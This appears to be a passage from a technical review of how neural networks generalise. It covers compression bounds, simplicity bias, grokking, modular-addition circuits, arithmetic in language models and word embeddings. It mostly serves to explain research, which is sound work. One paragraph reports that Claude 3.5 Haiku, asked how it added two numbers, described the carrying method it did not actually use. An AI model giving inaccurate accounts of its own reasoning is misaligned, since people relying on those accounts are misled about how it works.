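true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the learned rule, in a language fixed before anyone sees the data. The true error is the error rate on new cases from the same source.

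The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance, whose error rate on n random examples has at most an e^(−2nε²) chance of being lower than its true error rate by ε or more, just as a long run of coin flips rarely strays far from half heads. But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the data, and with enough candidates, some will fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all the candidates, giving a rule of K bits the share δ × 2^(−K). These shares add up to at most δ if no rule's description is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

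With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root for a rule of 1,000 bits is √(697.8 / 200,000), or about 0.06. If the rule makes no errors in training, it will therefore be wrong on at most about 6 per cent of new cases. A table that stores one yes-or-no answer for each example takes 100,000 bits, so the bound allows a gap of up to about 59 percentage points. Guessing yes or no is wrong only half the time, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the table will do better than guessing.

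The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A network with a billion parameters can still have a small K if they compress well. The size of a compressed file of the network is an upper limit on K, apart from a small correction.

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new cases, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs. It also shows only that a short rule can be trusted if training finds one, not that training will find one.

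K also depends on the language of the description. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a language that makes a rule short can always be swapped for one that makes it long. A contrived language could even give one particular table of random answers a one-bit name. The bound would still hold, because the language has to be fixed in advance, and the data would then be very unlikely to match that table. But the bound is useful only if the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen language. The choice matters less among ordinary programming languages, because the lengths they give a rule differ by no more than the length of a translator between them, though for a short rule the translator may be longer than the rule.

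### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the bias in untrained networks. Their network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

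A few functions appeared again and again, and all the frequent ones were simple. The researchers measured simplicity with a method from file compression, which counts the new patterns found while reading through a function's list of answers. By extrapolating from a fitted curve, they estimated that the most and least probable functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. They had to extrapolate because ten billion samples can directly show a range of only about ten orders of magnitude.

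An argument from information theory makes this result less surprising. If a computer runs random bits as a program, a particular K-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−K), so outputs with short programs are the most common. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related result for other kinds of mapping, which caps an output's probability at 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the mapping. This bound implies that any output with a high probability must be simple, though it doesn't prove that a mapping is biased.

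Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias towards simple functions in untrained networks affects how well trained ones generalise. They varied the strength of the bias by using networks with a certain type of unit, in which larger random starting weights make the bias weaker. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on those inputs, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias did much worse. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

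Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average one. It still failed, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the network with the stronger bias, each extra bit also roughly halved the probability of any single function, so the two effects cancelled, and a random setting of the parameters was about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. With the weaker bias, the probability fell too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, so a random setting was more likely to give a complex one.

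This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias themselves. But larger starting weights also change other things about a network, including how strongly it reacts to small differences in its input. The networks were also tiny, although Valle Pérez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a larger one that labelled 1,000 photographs. Other measures of complexity gave similar results here, but Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which of them best captures regularity in the real world. Complexity measures also failed to predict generalisation in a 2026 test.

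For language models, the evidence comes from compression. A generalization bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing, and for a long time every bound for large networks was vacuous. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtained the first useful bounds for models with up to nearly a billion parameters by training them in a restricted form that compresses extremely well. Larger models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better bounds.

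These heavily compressed models wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted each token as a data point, whereas earlier bounds had counted whole documents. This makes n much larger, so milder compression is enough, such as rounding the parameters after training. They obtained useful bounds for models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. The bounds show that such models have learned regularities that carry over to new text of the same kind, but not which regularities. A model can also satisfy the bounds while having memorised some books in full.

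### Double descent

If simplicity matters more than size, making a network larger won't necessarily make it overfit. In a pattern called double descent, a network's error on new cases often falls as the network grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The peak comes near the point where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. Morris and colleagues found a similar peak when they kept the model fixed and increased the amount of data.

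A model with just enough parameters to fit its training data can fit it in very few ways. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, and its one training example has an input of 0.1 and a target of 1. Only a weight of 10 fits. An input of 1 then gives an output of 10, and any error in the target is also multiplied by ten.

If the model has a second weight and a second input, which is 1 in the training example, every pair of weights with 0.1a + b = 1 fits. The smallest pair, measured by a² + b², is about a = 0.10 and b = 0.99. With these weights, the output is about 1.09 when both inputs are 1. The extra parameter lets the model fit the example with much smaller weights and give a less extreme answer elsewhere. In linear models like this one, gradient descent that starts from zero always finds the smallest weights that fit.

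Wilson argues that none of this is special to neural networks or requires a new theory, since the compression bound and related results of similar age already cover it. He reproduced double descent in a linear model. He also fitted data with a polynomial of degree 150, adding a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on the tenth power is 512 times as heavy as on the first. When the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, because that matches the data with the smallest penalty. When the data are pure noise, it curves enough to fit them perfectly. So the same model can generalise from orderly data and memorise noise, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Wilson calls this preference for lower powers a soft inductive bias, because it rules nothing out.

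Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves out part of the explanation. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, and they hold even if every function in the class is complicated. The newer accounts rely on a preference for individual functions that are smooth, or have small weights or short descriptions. In their view, calling all these properties "simplicity" makes an old principle seem to justify the preference, when it depends on an assumption about the data.

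The two positions are closer than they seem. Wilson's examples are good evidence that double descent is not peculiar to neural networks, and the compression bound is a theorem. But neither explains why photographs or English sentences have short descriptions in a form that networks can find. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers, including that the world is simple and that people collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available. They also discuss Batterman and Woodward's proposal that networks succeed on photographs because of specific statistical regularities in images. This kind of answer is the easiest to test, but researchers have to work it out separately for each kind of data.

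### Where the bias comes from

Some of the bias comes from a network's architecture, the pattern of connections its designers choose. Zhang and colleagues trained four architectures on the correct CIFAR-10 labels without regularisation. All four fitted the training pictures perfectly, but their accuracy on new pictures differed widely.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
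| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% |

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so what it learns about an ear in one corner also applies in the others. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position. But a bias that suits photographs may not suit other data. Teney and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, found that networks built from the most common type of unit have a simplicity bias that is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

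Architecture also determines how much of the space of possible parameter settings each function occupies. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this volume by setting parameters at random. If one function occupies a million times more of the space than another that fits equally well, training is more likely to reach the first, even if the training method has no bias of its own.

The training method, or optimiser, could add a further bias, as it does in the linear example. But an earlier version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that gradient descent finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as setting parameters at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training data. Gradient descent also failed to make up for the weaker bias in the networks that had it. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that networks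 trained by different methods generalise too, and that variants of gradient descent usually differ by a few percentage points at most. Volume therefore looks more important than the optimiser for whether these networks generalise at all.

Volume is probably not the whole explanation. In grokking, a network that already fits its training cases starts to get unseen ones right only after much more training, so it matters where the optimiser goes after the loss is low. Pressure towards small weights may influence where it goes. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights already strongly favours functions with short programs. But an explicit penalty on large weights isn't always needed. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from an Inception network trained without random cropping, accuracy on new pictures fell only from 86.03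 to 85.75 per cent.

### When the simplest rule is wrong

A bias towards simple functions can also be too strong. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target. This function matched all 64 training cases but got some of the others wrong.

The same can happen with clock sums if the training data contain only totals of 12 or less. Plain addition fits all of them and is shorter than the clock rule, which needs an extra step for larger totals. A learner biased toward shorter rules will therefore learn addition. The compression bound still holds because it doesn't cover the larger totals. More examples with small totals wouldn't help.

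*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. Such a solution may score well even on held-out data and still depend on a superficial feature, such as a background that often appears with one kind of animal. The paper proposes training a small network first. If that network succeeds at a task that ought to be hard, the data set probably contains a shortcut that a larger network would also learn.

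## What does a learned rule look like inside a network?

A preference for simple functions helps explain why training often finds a general rule, but not what form the rule takes in the parameters. Researchers know most about this form for clock sums, a task they call modular addition. They usually choose a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 97 or 113, numbered from 0. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 gives 7.

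### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table for an operation such as addition or division, then tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol that did not reveal its digits, so the networks could learn about 7 only from the equations that contained it.

In one run, the network trained on half the equations for division with 97 numbers and got almost all of them right within 1,000 training steps. On the unseen equations, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

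The delay grew quickly as the data shrank. When networks were trained on 25 to 30 per cent of one table, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose almost together. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised in the time available, even with 95 per cent of the table.

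A network can learn a rule without the long delay seen in grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, removed grokking from tasks like modular addition, and also produced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, so it is not limited to neural networks. Grokking is useful to researchers mainly because the model memorises well before it generalises, which lets them observe the change from one to the other.

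### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked. They had trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers on a 113-hour clock. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A step called attention then combines information from different tokens, and a layer of units processes the result.

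The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a number a, the embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs through all 113 numbers. The attention step and the units then combine the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

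cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which are the values for 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The angles add up to 420 degrees, but a full turn doesn't change a cosine or a sine, so the network doesn't need a step for subtracting 12.

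It still has to turn the angle into an answer. It gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc

and then converts the scores to probabilities. For 9 + 5, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 hours, a single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At a frequency of 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one hour short of a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the answer that is wrong by 8 would total about 1.4 and the correct one 5.

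This is a rule in the sense used so far, because a short description covers all 12,769 cases, including the 70 per cent left out of training. It is also narrow, because the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and nothing in the circuit would let it add on a clock of a different size.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because a neat pattern in its weights doesn't prove that the network uses it. They found that 433 of the network's 512 units each closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those units' activity with their formulas' outputs, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

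Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The units influence the scores through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Blocking those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

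Together these results pass the hardest of the three tests for a rule, which is to find the mechanism, alter it and see the answers change as predicted. Few other networks have passed this test so fully. The analysis took a lot of manual work, even for a network with one layer and one task.

### Before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they used two measures to look for earlier traces of it in saved copies of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the circuit starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers it had previously memorised.

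| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network memorises in the first period and builds the circuit in the second, while its performance on both seen and unseen pairs barely changes. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only in the third, when it removes what it had memorised. The circuit therefore develops gradually, and accuracy rises suddenly because the memorised answers stop interfering with it. The image classifier that Merullo and colleagues edited also gave better answers after the researchers deleted its memorised labels.

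The accuracy alone would have shown no progress for 8,000 epochs. But these measures can't serve as an early warning, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, reports that researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

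### Why the general circuit wins

Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used it to explain why a network that already gets every training case right goes on changing. Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once all the answers are right, the network can still lower its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually need larger parameters, which cost more. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces a given score with the smallest norm. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

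A general circuit needs the same norm however many examples there are, since it already handles new ones, whereas a memorising circuit needs a larger norm as it stores more examples. Suppose that, for the same score, the general circuit needs a norm of 30, while the memorising circuit needs 20 for 500 examples and 50 for 3,000. After training, the network will rely mainly on the memorising circuit with the small dataset and on the general circuit with the large one. The two circuits need the same norm at a critical dataset size somewhere in between.

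Grokking also requires the efficient general circuit to be slower to learn than the memorising one. The network then memorises first and later shifts its norm from the memorising circuit to the general one. Varma and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time in a simplified simulation. The network never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient, and it generalised without delay when both circuits were equally fast to learn.

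The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect: a network that has grokked should lose the rule if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising them then takes smaller weights than applying the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were always right, then continued training them on only part of it, without adding or changing any equations. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

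Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. At least six of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs jumped late in training to a middling accuracy, such as 83 per cent, and were still there when training ended. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it, so this result supports the theory less strongly than the loss of the rule does.

The main difficulty is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in the division run described above, though the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied did not grok without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself pushes networks towards efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would fit the longer delays without weight decay. They didn't test this, and they leave open why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

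He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, have since worked out part of how a network learns its frequencies. In their networks, each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest and has the best-aligned incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the rest, until the unit responds to it alone. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each unit ends up with, and two networks can learn the same rule using different frequencies. The researchers mostly trained on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs. When they held some pairs back, the networks first memorised the training pairs, then generalised in two stages as weight decay removed the remaining noise.

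### Model size

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division. They found that networks with ample capacity to store the whole training set still learned the rule without any delay, rather than memorising first, provided that they were not too large.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. For each size of network, they measured how many epochs it took to generalise on division and how many to fit random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more. Below a certain size, networks generalised faster than they memorised, and there was no grokking. Above that size, the network could memorise the answers before it had learned the rule, and the jump came late.

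Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which every run began to show a delay (rank correlation 0.988), but as a prediction it was typically about 48 per cent too high. Curves fitted to those ten primes implied that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

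This account complements circuit efficiency, which determines the circuit that dominates if training goes on long enough, by explaining which circuit appears first. A large network that has memorised its data may therefore still learn a general rule with more training, but stopping early leaves the memorising version. Song and Ye caution that their measure of generalising time probably includes some memorising, and that any change in training settings requires new measurements. Their results for deeper networks were inconclusive.

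### One algorithm or several?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and reported that similar networks with a simpler form of attention used another method, which they named the "Pizza". Taking one network apart therefore may not tell us how the others work.

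The Pizza also begins with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, or 60, which is again 2 o'clock. For 1 + 1, the average is at 30 degrees, which also doubles to 60. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza.

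The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. More generally, the score for each candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the inputs move apart. Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence in the network with simpler attention. When they isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. With one circle the network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, but with three it got 91.4 per cent. Two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

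Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock. The input to its units had the same disc shape as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

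Algebra shows how close the two descriptions are. Suppose that each unit adds the waves for its two inputs, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and squares the sum, and that its output weight for each candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). He and colleagues found this doubling of φ, the unit's starting angle, in their trained networks. The square contains the product cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ), so each unit multiplies the waves by adding and squaring. If the starting angles are spread evenly round the circle, the terms that depend on φ cancel when the units' outputs are added together. The total is then proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a Pizza-like factor.

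A more abstract description covers both. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only hour that fits both. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that this works whenever the clock's size splits into factors that share no divisor other than 1. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to an approximate group. At a frequency of 14, for example, candidates that differ by 8 look nearly alike, and the other frequencies distinguish them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all the networks studied so far follow this scheme. They predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the clock's size, and found that it did in networks with several layers or trainable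 embeddings.

Whether two networks have learned the same rule therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. These researchers agree that the networks represent numbers as points on circles and combine several frequencies, but they disagree about how a network uses the points for two numbers to compute their sum.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models are trained on sums mixed in with vast amounts of other text, and several groups have looked in them for mechanisms as tidy as the modular addition circuit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a partial match in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal notation, and the height tracks the number's size.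 When the researchers replaced the models' internal activity with points on a fitted helix, the models could still do much of the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by a version of the Clock.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They found many individual units that each responded to one simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each unit raised the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model produced the correct answer when enough of these increases added up. Switching off the units relevant to a sum made the model more likely to get it wrong. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, which is neither a single algorithm nor a store of memorised sums.

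The two findings may be compatible. In the modular addition networks, too, a single unit only favours a broad group of answers, and the network gets the exact sum by combining many units. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 could be a separate trick, or it could be reading from a circle that repeats every ten numbers. The difference matters for new cases because a collection of tricks can fail on some numbers, while a circle covers all the numbers on it in the same way. Researchers would need to explain how the units work together across many sums to tell which is right, and neither study fully does this.

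*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The path for the last digit resembles a small lookup table, but the model also used it in text that required the same addition without writing it as a sum. The model had therefore stored a fact it could use generally, which doesn't fit neatly under either memorising or following a rule.

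When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. That method is common in its training text, and the model had evidently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it adds. The researchers traced these paths through a simplified substitute that captures only part of what the model does, then checked them by intervening on the model itself.

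Units that each handle a narrow range of sums could also explain why the edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged arithmetic so badly, though nobody has shown that their model contained such units.

### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can give perfect outputs while its internal organisation is poor. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture by calculating each point's colour from its position. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly picked the images they found interesting and the software varied the networks that produced them. They trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished image.

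The outputs were nearly identical, but changing single weights had different effects. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and others changed the face in similarly meaningful ways. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation because the network handles what should be one feature in several unconnected pieces and mixes it with other features. They suggest that large models may have the same fault, which would make them less reliable on unusual inputs and harder to teach new things.

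The comparison shows that outputs alone can't reveal how well a network is organised. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each trained network had only one picture to reproduce, and nothing in its training rewarded treating a mouth as a unit. The Picbreeder networks had evolved through a long series of other images, which people chose because they liked them. Gradient descent also doesn't always produce fractured internals, since it found a compact circuit for modular addition. But in that case one rule generated all the data, and weight decay removed everything else over thousands of epochs.

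## How can predicting the next word produce representations of meaning?

A language model learns about words only from the examples that contain them, much as the modular addition networks learned about numbers. When it trains only on text, it can connect "cold" to low temperatures only through the passages in which "cold" occurs. Yet researchers find that a model's internal activity groups words and passages by what they are about. They can now derive some of this grouping from counts of how often words occur together.

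### Words and their neighbours

In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the linguist Zellig Harris pointed out that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same contexts, and argued that differences in meaning correlate with differences in context. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The claim that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings became known as the distributional hypothesis. The similarity in meaning can be loose, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts.

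Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, gives the idea an exact form. It compares how often a word w and a neighbouring word c occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = ln [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

Suppose a program goes through a short text and lists 10,000 pairs, each consisting of a word and one of its neighbours. "Ice" is the word in 100 pairs, and "cold" is the neighbour in 200. If the two were unrelated, we would expect them together in 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 pairs. If they occur together in 20, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is ln 10, or about 2.3. "Steam" is also the word in 100 pairs, but only one of them has "cold" as the neighbour. Their ratio is 0.5 and their PMI is about −0.7, so "steam" occurs with "cold" less often than by chance.

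Each word then has a row of PMI values, one for each possible neighbour, and words with similar uses have similar rows. But the full table is enormous, and most of its cells have a count of zero, for which the PMI is minus infinity. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. It paired each word with at most four neighbours, so the text supplied at most 6 billion pairs, too few to fill most of the table.

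### What word2vec learns

Word2vec, a program that Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, replaces the table with short vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, here usually a few hundred. Each word has one vector for when it is the word in a pair and another for when it is the neighbour. The program trains the vectors to distinguish real pairs from random ones. For every real pair, it makes k fake ones by keeping the word and drawing neighbours at random. The model's estimate that a pair is real is

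1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

where w·c is the product of the two vectors: multiply them number by number and add up the results.

With k = 5, the program sees "ice" with "cold" 20 times among the real pairs and about 5 × 2 = 10 times among the fake ones. The best estimate is therefore that this pair is real two times in three, or odds of 2 to 1. The formula gives those odds when w·c = ln 2, or about 0.7, which is the PMI of 2.3 minus ln 5. Levy and Goldberg proved that the same holds for every pair:

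w·c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

The training objective contains no PMI formula. PMI appears because it is the quantity that best distinguishes real neighbours from random ones.

The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they never are. With 1,000 numbers per vector, the training objective still fell 6 to 7.4 per cent short of its best possible value. Short vectors can't store the whole table, much as a language model can't store all of its training text, so they have to approximate the table using patterns that many words share.

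Karkada, Simon and colleagues worked out which patterns a close approximation of word2vec learns (*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, 2025). Training picks out the strongest patterns in a table that closely resembles the PMI table. It learns them one at a time, and learns a pattern that is twice as strong roughly twice as fast. When they trained on Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic, so gradient descent learned broad subjects before finer distinctions.

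### Why analogies become differences

Word2vec became famous for a kind of arithmetic that nobody trained its vectors to do. If one takes the vector for "king", subtracts the one for "man" and adds the one for "woman", the result lies close to the vector for "queen".

The explanation starts from ratios. Suppose that every neighbouring word x distinguishes "king" from "queen" to the same degree as it distinguishes "man" from "woman":

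p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

If "his" is four times as common near "man" as near "woman", for example, it is also four times as common near "king" as near "queen". Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = PMI(man, x) − PMI(woman, x)

Each PMI is a dot product of two vectors plus the same constant, and the constants cancel. So the vector king − queen − man + woman has a dot product of zero with every possible neighbour's vector. If these neighbour vectors cover all the dimensions, only the zero vector has this property, so king − man + woman = queen.

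*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why the ratios should match. In its model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute multiplies the chance of a given neighbour by its own factor. Being royal might make "throne" 30 times as likely, whatever the word's gender. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each attribute contributes a fixed vector to every word that has it. The analogies therefore hold exactly in this model for vectors built from PMI, however strong the attributes are, but they hold well for vectors built from the raw ratios only under restrictive conditions. Wikipedia vectors built from the logarithms also did better than those built from the raw ratios on 19,544 standard analogy questions.

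Real attributes are not independent, although the result still held when Korchinski and colleagues added noise and removed most of the vocabulary. Allen and Hospedales, in *Analogies Explained*, criticized earlier explanations for making assumptions that fail in practice, and the same criticism applies to assuming independence. The famous examples also somewhat overstate how well the analogies work. Tal Linzen showed in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016) that the usual test excludes the three starting words from the possible answers, and that without this rule the nearest word is often one of them.

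### From words to contexts

Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A language model computes new internal activity at every position, so it can represent the whole text so far. Training encourages this because information about the earlier text helps the model predict the next word.

A model's average loss in a given context is lowest when its next-token distribution matches how often each token actually follows. Suppose an opening about a freezer is followed by "cold" 90 per cent of the time and "hot" 10 per cent, and an equally common opening about an oven has the reverse proportions. If both openings produce the same final activity, the model must give the same distribution for both. The best such distribution is 50 per cent for each word, with an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the activity differs, the model can match both distributions,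 and the average loss falls to about 0.33. Training therefore favours activity that differs between contexts with different continuations.

The next word in a text depends on the topic, the language, who is speaking and what has happened so far, so many distinctions that improve prediction are ones people would call differences in meaning. Distinctions represented at one position can also help predict words beyond the next one, because later positions in a transformer draw on activity from earlier ones. Representing a distinction that never affects the text would not reduce the loss.

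This argument shows that the activity must differ between such contexts, but not that similar contexts must have similar activity. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes a simulation in which 40 inputs had eight labels, each a combination of a colour and a shape. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar internal activity. With much more training, this similarity declined and the labels moved towards being equally far apart. The later arrangement separates the labels but no longer shows what they have in common. Large language models may never reach that stage, because their texts allow many continuations and they train on most passages only a few times. The result still suggests that meaningful groupings depend on both the loss and the order in which gradient descent learns patterns.

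### Features as directions

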